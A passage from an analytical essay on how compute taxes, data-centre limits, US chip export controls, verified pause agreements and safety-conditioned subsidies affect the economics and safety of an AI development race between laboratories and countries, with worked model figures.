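Sastry and colleagues say that control over compute could be used, among other things, to slow or speed up AI progress as a whole. They also advise governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

One well-known proposal would tax the use of AI instead of chips. In 2025 Dario Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would take perhaps 3% of an AI company's revenue each time someone uses a model. If the tax took 3% of a $100 billion prize, each of two developers would cut its spending on the race from $12.5 billion to $12.1 billion. In a shortage, the price of compute would fall by 3% instead, and the developers would buy as much as before.

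A tax on chip-hours can have a larger effect, but only after suppliers have had time to respond. The table applies a 25% tax to examples from earlier sections, assuming that in the long run nobody supplies chips for less than $4 an hour.

| | While the chip stock is fixed | After supply adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Price developers pay per chip-hour | $4 | $5 |
| Spending by each of two developers | $12.5 billion | $12.5 billion |
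| Chip-hours each buys | 3.125 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Total safety in the worked case with θ = 0.5 | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Total safety in the worked case with θ = 1.5 | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Length of Gan's takeoff, at unchanged research shares | 18.0 months | 19.3 months |
| Developers that enter, if entry takes 5 billion chip-hours | 3 | 2 |

Total safety changes by less than one percentage point in either direction. The delay of about five weeks could disappear if racing laboratories moved chips from serving customers to research.

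The tax may matter most for whether new developers enter. It raises the entry cost from $20 billion to $25 billion, so a third developer that expects to gain $22.2 billion would enter without the tax but not with it. In Gan's takeoff model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% in a race between two laboratories and 75% in a race between three. A tax introduced now would mostly keep out newcomers, because a higher entry cost gives developers that have already paid to enter no reason to leave.

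### Limits on building data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, not the danger of an AI race.

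A building limit leaves running chips in place, so at first it changes little. It can even speed up construction for a while, if developers rush to start before it takes effect. Later it works much like a tax. If limits hold the supply of chip-hours 20% below what it would have been, the price in the example rises from $4 to $5. But the extra $5 billion a year goes to whoever already owns data centres, including some of the racers, such as Google, and none of it goes to the government.

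A single town's limit has a much smaller effect, because a developer can build elsewhere. Electricity makes up only about 4% of the rent of an H100, so moving to a place where power costs 50% more would add about 2% to the rent. The delay would probably matter more. Suppose limits everywhere stopped all new capacity for the first six months of Gan's 18-month takeoff, after which compute grew at its old pace. If laboratories kept their research shares the same, the takeoff would last 21.7 months. Scattered local votes fall far short of such a freeze, though they could come closer to it if many more places followed.

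### Limits that stop at the border

A tax or building limit in the United States alone leaves the price foreign developers pay for compute unchanged, or even lowers it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country six months behind the leader to the takeoff model. If both countries race, the probability of a catastrophe somewhere is 80% in that model.

Some rules that make the leader's own systems safer raise the global probability of catastrophe when the follower keeps racing. One such rule caps the monthly risk that the leading country's developers may take. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65% when the follower is left out of the calculation, but raises the global probability from 80% to 97% when the follower races. The cap slows the leader mainly near the end, when systems are most dangerous, and the follower then catches up. A rule that sets capability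 research at 5% of compute and safety research at 25% from the start lowers the global probability to 41%, because it spreads out the delay and allows much more safety research.

A national building limit shares some of the cap's weakness. It slows the growth of compute, so the shortfall starts small and is largest near the end. Unlike the second rule, it adds no safety research.

### The US rule of 19 November 2026

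The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has sometimes loosened the rules. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. The chips would apparently have to pass through the United States for testing and be subject to a 25% tariff on entry, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). The tariff would act as a 25% tax on compute for licensed Chinese buyers, which their American rivals don't pay.

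Chinese companies also used chips abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that their foreign subsidiaries needed licences too, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) explains. That left renting from data centres owned by someone else. The new rule covers this route, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

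- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Compute is significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.
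- The rule also applies if a data centre receives chips for a permitted use and later switches them to Chinese customers.
- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences as well, with an exception for qualifying US-owned users.

At the mid-October rent, 760 H100s cost about $18 million a year, a tiny fraction of what a leading laboratory spends. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres. That could work for experiments, but a large training run needs many chips working closely together.

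### How a control changes both sides' prices

Chips that one side can't rent become available to the other. In the example where two developers share 6.25 billion chip-hours at $4 per chip-hour, a control might limit one of them to 1.25 billion. If nobody else wants the remaining chips, the price must fall to $2.22 before the other developer will rent them all. That developer would then win two times out of three. The restricted developer's shadow price, which is the value to it of one more chip-hour, would be $8.89.

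In Loury's model, a chip control that restricts only one developer lengthens the expected wait for the first success by only 5%, because the favoured developer's gain in speed offsets most of its rival's loss. The wait would lengthen by 22% if the chips withheld from the restricted developer disappeared.

Prices moved in the expected directions in November. The rent of a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November, according to the Liquid Compute index cited in *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026). *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that Liquid Compute's chief executive said Asian data centres were trying to find US customers for their capacity. The black-market price of a B300 rack surged to $2.8 million, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas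 cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

The rule can't explain all of the drop in rents, since AI shares also fell sharply that month. The drop in rents may not last. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reports that Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments, so fewer new chips may reach data centres there.

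The effect on safety depends on whether the leader's price falls as the laggard's rises. The next table uses the two main worked cases, in which both developers start with a price of 1.

| Leader's price | Laggard's price | Total safety, θ = 0.5 | Total safety, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 2 | 62.9% | 84.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 64.9% | 84.7% |

At θ = 0.5, doubling only the laggard's price makes the race more dangerous. The laggard raises safety's share of its spending from 75% to 78%, but the same money buys half as much safety compute, so its s falls from 4.0 to 3.5. If the leader's price also halves, the leader's s rises to 4.9, which more than offsets the laggard's fall. At θ = 1.5, the laggard's s rises despite the higher price because its weaker system is easier to make safe.

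Each of these changes is about a point or less. Stafford and colleagues describe a larger danger, which is that a hostile laggard gambles on an unsafe system while it still has some hope of winning. Chinese developers were only months behind in late 2026, and relations between the two governments are poor. On that model, a control that leaves China slightly further behind is riskier than one that puts the lead out of reach, though nobody knows how large a gap that would take.

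### How much a control delays a rival

The best evidence of delay so far comes from anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute. Its competitor Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which the new rule could delay until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

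Moonshot's figure is a forecast for a complete loss of access to foreign chips, which hasn't happened, but it suggests how much the company depends on them. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model, a laboratory that takes twice as long to do the same research has lost three-quarters of its compute. After one release that took twice as long, Moonshot would be about six months further behind than on its usual schedule.

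One source also blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Distillation lets a laboratory benefit from compute that its rival paid for. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated distillation methods and presents them partly as a response to the chip controls.

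Gan compares slowing a follower's own research with limiting what it learns from the leader. In the two-country model, learning from the leader at first accounts for 81% of the follower's progress, and its own research accounts for the rest. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. Slowing the follower's own research by 25%, which would take a 44% cut in its research compute, lengthens this to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. The 81% follows from the scenario's assumptions about the size of the lead, not from measurement. But if it is roughly right, protecting algorithms and model outputs deserves at least as much attention as controlling chips.

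### Whether scarcity makes a rival stronger

Critics of export controls argue that scarcity forces Chinese labs to become more efficient. They can point to GLM-5.4, which Z.AI released in November. It has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and The Business Times reports that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander (2025) rejects this argument. He thinks researchers in both countries already work as hard as they can on efficiency, and that Chinese models need as much compute as American ones to reach the same level. He also argues that if losing chips made a country's developers stronger, the United States should welcome safety rules strict enough to leave its own developers with fewer chips.

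GLM-5.4's smaller size makes it cheaper to run, but size alone doesn't show how much compute went into developing it. Even a real gain in efficiency helps China catch up only until American laboratories copy it. If both sides need a third as much compute, the side with more chips keeps the same proportional lead.

Chinese-made chips are a more lasting threat to the controls. They limit how far controls can raise the price of compute. Suppose a Chinese chip rents for $4 an hour and does half the work of an American chip. Once the Chinese chips are plentiful, a Chinese developer never has to pay more than $8 for the work of one American chip-hour, however strict the controls are. Sastry and colleagues list such decoupling among the risks of using compute as a policy tool, since controls give the excluded country a reason to build its own supply.

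On that view, selling China some chips would slow its chip industry down. Alexander replied that China wants self-sufficiency in any case and would use imported chips while it develops its own. He expected China to need a decade or more to catch up. I find his reply convincing about the government's aims but less convincing about Chinese companies, which have more reason to buy and improve domestic chips when they can't get better ones.

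### Safety rules and chip sales compared

Alexander argued that safety rules barely affect the race with China, while chip sales affect it a great deal. He put the American advantage in total compute at ten to one. Safety testing for one leading model might cost $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training it, but people at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits. A 2% cost would reduce a tenfold advantage to about 9.8. On chip sales, he cited Institute for Progress estimates that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, and ten times as much with it. Allowing the direct sales then under discussion would cut the ratio to about 1.7, and in a scenario with more aggressive exports, China would add more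 compute than the United States.

The contest model gives the same relative sizes. With β = 0.5, a developer with ten times its rival's compute wins 76.0% of the time, and one with 9.8 times wins 75.8%. If such sales continued for years, the total advantage would approach 1.7 times, at which the developer wins only 56.6% of the time. A rule that took a third of the leader's compute would still leave it with a 72% chance of winning.

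Alexander's weakest assumption is that the advantage in compute produces a lead of one to two years. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, while export controls were in force. By December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind, or somewhat more on private tests. If ideas spread this fast, a compute advantage matters less than Alexander supposed, and his case for export controls is weaker. Abiri argues that the case for giving up safety to protect the lead is weaker too.

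A short lead also makes lost time more important than lost compute. In Gan's takeoff, 2% less compute delays the leader by about three days. A rule that held back each new system for a month of testing would delay the leader about nine times as long, using up a third of a three-month lead. Alexander's 1% includes an allowance for delay, but a percentage of training costs is a poor measure of delay.

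### Limits by agreement

If both countries slowed down together, the leader would not have to give up its lead. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors who count chips and audit data centres. Gan asks how long such a pause could last if each country might secretly break it.

During the pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, so the gap between their systems stays the same. But their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. If it waits two years to cheat, it has far more compute and needs only 5.7 months. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time.

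Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. If the other country finds out in time, it resumes development and both are back in a race. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of discovery is at least

(3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1) = 32%.

Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to discover cheating. It also has to cost less than 1.5, the amount each country gains from pausing instead of racing.

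| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out after 18.9 months, well short of the proposed five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the pause couldn't begin. If the follower made a verified commitment to match the leader's safety research, cooperation would be more valuable and the limit would rise to 25.5 months. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these durations aren't forecasts.

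The growth rate of compute is among the inputs that most affect when the pause reaches its limit. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the pause would reach its limit after 10.9 months. If the agreement also froze both countries' stocks of chips, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months or more, and the pause would have no limit in the model. A shared building limit could make a pause last much longer, as long as inspectors could find hidden data centres.

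Export controls affect an agreement to pause in two opposite ways. A follower with less compute takes longer to catch up, which makes cheating easier to deter. If a follower six months behind had as much compute as the leader and did not need to learn from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no pause would be possible at the baseline cost of monitoring. But a follower also gains less from pausing if it has to accept a weaker position. If the leader could expect 55% of the strategic control after a race, instead of 50%, the pause could last only 10.8 months.

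The benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to complete the takeoff can end the danger from both, for example by defending against the other's systems. If it can, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower instead carries on and remains dangerous until it finishes too, the probability after the same pause is 79%.

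## Subsidies, public compute and discounts tied to safety

Taxes and controls make compute more expensive, but governments and cloud companies also make it cheaper for developers they want to help. Most of this help comes without safety conditions.

### Help with no safety conditions

Several Chinese cities pay part of AI companies' compute bills. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) cites 2024 figures for two of them. Beijing set aside 100 million yuan a year for companies offering services based on large AI models, and covered up to 30% of their computing costs. Shenzhen set aside 500 million yuan and covered up to 50%.

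These sums are tiny next to the leaders' budgets. Shenzhen's 500 million yuan is roughly $70 million, enough to rent about 2,900 H100s for a year at the mid-October price. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $70 million on compute and infrastructure about every 16 hours. A subsidy of this size can't bring a newcomer into the race for the most capable systems. It mostly helps companies that adapt existing models, and in a shortage their extra demand slightly raises the price of chips for the companies in the race.

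Such a subsidy may not even help those companies' customers. In a model with one AI provider and two competing firms that adapt its system, Qian and colleagues found that consumers gain from a compute subsidy only if the costs of computing and preparing data are already low.

Public research compute usually goes to academics, who aren't in the race. If a government lent them 5,000 H100s for a year, the chips would be worth $120 million in rent but equal only 0.3% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. The loan would affect the race mainly through the methods the academics published, which could make it safer or more dangerous depending on whether those methods helped safety research or performance research more.

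Governments can also subsidise electricity, but halving its price would cut the rent of an H100 by only about 2%. A developer whose chips need three times as much power for the same work would save three times as much. Cheap power is therefore worth more to a country that can't buy the most efficient chips.

Cloud companies' help can be much larger, and it goes to chosen developers. Jensen and colleagues say these companies regularly offer special prices, and mention Google Cloud's partnership with the software company C3.ai and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Such a deal lets one developer pay less for compute than its rivals, which can make a rival that falls behind less careful.

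### Why aid for safety can pay for performance

A donor that wants to improve safety can't fully control how a developer uses its chips. Jensen and colleagues call this a moral hazard, and it remains even if the donor knows everything about the developers. If each developer in the worked case with θ = 0.5 has a fixed ration of chips and a donor doubles it, the developers will put about a third of the extra chips into performance.

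Restricting the gift to safety work may achieve nothing. Each developer in that case already buys $9.6 billion of safety compute. If a donor gives it $2 billion of compute restricted to safety, the developer can obey the rule, buy only $7.6 billion itself and keep the $2 billion it saves. It then has as much compute for each use as before, and total safety stays at 64%. A developer that had been short of cash could spend the $2 billion on performance. The gift adds safety compute only if it is larger than what the developer would have bought anyway, or if the donor makes sure the developer doesn't cut its own safety spending.

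### A discount for reaching a safety level

A donor can instead pay for results, for example by offering a discount for passing a safety audit. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that such a discount is "probably much better" than a simple change in price. The full paper leaves these contracts to future work, but its model can be used to calculate how large the discount would have to be.

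Suppose a developer in the worked case with θ = 0.5 gets a discount on all its compute if its system has at least a 90% chance of causing no disaster (s = 9). At present that chance is 80%, and the developer expects to lose $16.8 billion from the race. Its rival ignores the standard and keeps to its original plan.

At the smallest discount that works, the developer's best way to comply uses compute with a full price of $31.4 billion, nearly all of it for safety. Its expected gain from the prize is $27.6 billion and its expected loss from a disaster is $28.0 billion. At full price it would therefore expect to lose $31.8 billion, which is $15.0 billion worse than ignoring the standard. The discount has to make up this difference:

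smallest discount = 15.0 / 31.4 = 48%.

A less demanding standard is much cheaper to meet. A discount of 18% is enough for an 86% chance of no disaster (s = 6).

The smallest discount needed for the 90% standard also depends on the prize and on the rival. In the last column of the table, the rival gets the same discount. A disaster costs each developer $100 billion in every case.

| Prize | Rival ignores the standard | Rival meets the standard |
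|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 48% | 44% |
| $200 billion | 54% | 51% |

A larger prize requires a larger discount because a developer that diverts effort to safety gives up more when it falls behind. A developer loses less by complying if its rival complies too, since the rival then also puts less into performance. With a prize of $100 billion and a discount between 44% and 48%, each developer will comply only if it expects the other to. A donor might therefore have to offer 48% at first, but could lower the discount to 44% once both had complied.

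These figures assume a perfect audit. Suppose the auditor wrongly fails 10% of safe developers and wrongly passes 20% of unsafe ones. On average, a developer that complies gets the discount on only $28.3 billion of its $31.4 billion of compute. One that ignores the standard gets it on $2.6 billion of its $12.8 billion. If their plans stay the same, the smallest discount rises to

15.0 / (28.3 − 2.6) = 58%.

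If safe and unsafe developers were equally likely to pass the audit, the discount would be an ordinary subsidy. Accurate audits will be hard to achieve because an auditor can't observe the chance of a disaster directly and has to rely on tests, which a developer may learn to pass without making its system safer.

With a good audit, both developers meet the 90% standard if doing so gets them half off compute, and total safety rises from 64% to 81%. Without the condition, the same discount raises it only to 66.7%. The conditional discount costs the donor more, $19.3 billion per developer instead of $12.9 billion, because developers buy more compute. But spending the larger amount without the condition would still raise total safety only to about 67.6%.

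The conditional discount also slows the race. Developers use 43% less compute for performance than they did at full price, because any gain in performance would require more safety work to meet the standard.

Six leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) agreed to outside audits when they signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House in September 2026. Gan describes the accord as voluntary, with four layers of safety controls, including an independent external auditor. Google and Nvidia also sell compute or chips, so each could tie its prices to the audit results. However, the accord sets no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish what the auditors find.

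### Paying only for safety compute

A donor could also subsidise only the compute that developers use for safety. The donor would have to check what the chips are used for, but not how safe the finished system is.

Let r_s be the price of safety compute and r_p the price of performance compute. In the model, what a developer spends on each use still depends only on s, so the two prices affect s only through

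r_s^(−α) · r_p^(θβ).

Cheaper safety compute therefore raises s whatever the value of θ, so the donor doesn't need to know whether θ is above or below α/β, which nobody has measured. The table shows total safety in the two main worked cases.

| θ | No subsidy | All compute at half price | Only safety compute at half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.0% | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| 1.5 | 84.0% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

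The narrower subsidy works better in both cases and costs less. Developers still respond by racing harder. At θ = 0.5, each raises its spending on performance from $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion. In Gan's race model, the same kind of response offsets 26% to 34% of the gain from more productive safety research.

A larger problem is that the subsidy gives developers a reason to label performance work as safety work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Making an agent follow instructions more reliably, for example, could honestly count as either. At θ = 1.5, the subsidy stops helping once developers relabel about 74% of their performance compute. If they relabelled all of it, they would pay half price for all their compute, and the race would be more dangerous than with no subsidy.

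A donor could reduce this problem by paying only for work that customers don't reward. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* argues that fierce competition should lead companies to prevent many kinds of accident without help, but that they neglect research into catastrophic risks. That research is also less likely to improve the product, so companies would find it harder to pass off performance work as research of this kind.

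### Rewarding safe developers or punishing unsafe ones

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared rewards with punishments in a model of two-team races. A safe team pays a small cost each round and advances one step. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances faster, but if it wins, it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

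If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the outcome without incentives depends on the risk of disaster:

- Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and the teams as a group are better off for it, because the extra speed outweighs the risk.
- Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development still spreads, but the teams would be better off if all were safe.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any help.

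At a risk of 60%, for example, two unsafe teams racing each other earn about 0.6 times as much as two safe teams (40% of 1.5). But an unsafe team always beats a safe one to the prize, so a safe team can't stay competitive.

In this model, rival teams apply the incentives to each other, although Jensen and colleagues describe them as government taxes and subsidies. A team can punish a rival that has just been unsafe by slowing it down, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge. It can also reward a safe rival by helping it speed up. In both cases, the team that punishes or rewards gives up some of its own speed.

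Han and colleagues found that punishment reduces unsafe development in the middle range of risk, and can do so even if it slows the punishing team as much as its target. But when it slows the target a lot and the punishing team only a little, it also causes what they call over-regulation by suppressing unsafe development at risks below 33%, where the group benefits from speed.

Rewards don't have this drawback, but they are usually less effective than punishment. In the middle range they work better only if the giver gives up a lot and the recipient gains much more, as when the giver loses 1.5 steps per round and the recipient gains three. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards while the risk is unknown, and punishment once it is clearly high.

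In this model, a disaster harms only the team that causes it, and the case for tolerating unsafe development depends on that. If a disaster also harmed rivals and the public, speed would be worth the risk less often, and a penalty that looks excessive in the model could be the right one.

A government discount differs from these rewards because no team has to give up speed to provide it. If the discount raised a safe team's speed from 1 to 1.25, the paper's formula implies that safe development would spread at risks above 72% instead of 78%. Raising it to 1.5, the speed of unsafe teams, would remove their advantage entirely. People may need a stronger incentive to choose safe development than the formula implies. In an experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which used speeds of 1 for safe and 1.5 for unsafe development, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time even at a maximum risk of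 90%.

### Subsidies and fines in the AI supply chain

Many AI products involve two companies, one that builds the model and one that adapts it for customers. A safety subsidy can fail if it goes to the wrong company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models a single provider that serves several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training.

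Suppose each firm wants 100 units of safety training in total and the provider supplies 60, so the firm adds 40. If a subsidy leads the provider to supply 80, the firm adds only 20, and the total is still 100. A subsidy to the firms would raise the total, because each would then want more than 100. Subsidising the provider improves safety only when the provider already supplies at least as much training as the firms want.

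Fines and audits avoid the public cost of subsidies. Higher fines make each accident more expensive, so companies invest more in safety. A minimum standard backed by audits raises safety unless companies already meet it. But both measures reduce profits, and a very strict standard could lead companies to stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market. This is also over-regulation, because customers lose a useful product. Subsidies raise both profits and safety, and a government could recover part of their cost by taxing the companies.

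The model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. A fine that works well against bad legal advice would be much less effective against a disaster, because the damage could far exceed what the company can pay.

### A public developer that puts safety first

A government could also fund its own developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a cautious public entrant can improve welfare "in some environments". The reasoning, according to UChicago Harris, is that a government project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. UChicago Harris also says Switzerland is now pursuing a similar approach.

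One objection to a public developer is that it adds a competitor, and the same research finds that more competitors make a race more dangerous. The earlier example illustrating the critical number of firms provides a test. Each developer has resources of R = 0.2, a disaster costs each firm $50 billion, and the risk of disaster equals the share of resources that the winner put into speed. The public developer always puts 10% of its resources into speed.

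| Developers | Each private firm's share for speed | Risk of disaster on arrival | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two private | 29.7% | 29.7% | 8.4 years |
| Three private | 31.8% | 31.8% | 5.2 years |
| Two private, one public | 30.2% | 27.3% | 7.1 years |
| One private, one public | 27.4% | 22.7% | 13.4 years |

The objection is partly right, because the two private firms become slightly less careful when the public developer joins the race and gives them another rival for the prize. The overall risk still falls, since the public developer wins about 14% of the time and is much safer when it does. But if political pressure led it to put more than about 26% of its resources into speed, the race would be more dangerous than if it had stayed out.

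The public developer helps most when it replaces a private firm. The remaining firm then faces a slower and safer rival, and becomes more careful itself. This suggests that a government worried about the number of competitors should consider taking over or converting an existing developer instead of starting a new one.

Gan considers a race between three laboratories in which one slows to the pace that would be best for all three together. The other two then cut capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction if all three had to slow to that pace.

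In all these results, the cautious developer has as much compute as its rivals. Matching Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026 would cost a government almost $40 billion a year, more than 500 times the size of Shenzhen's subsidy programme. With a much smaller budget, a public developer would rarely win, and its private rivals would have little reason to change their plans.
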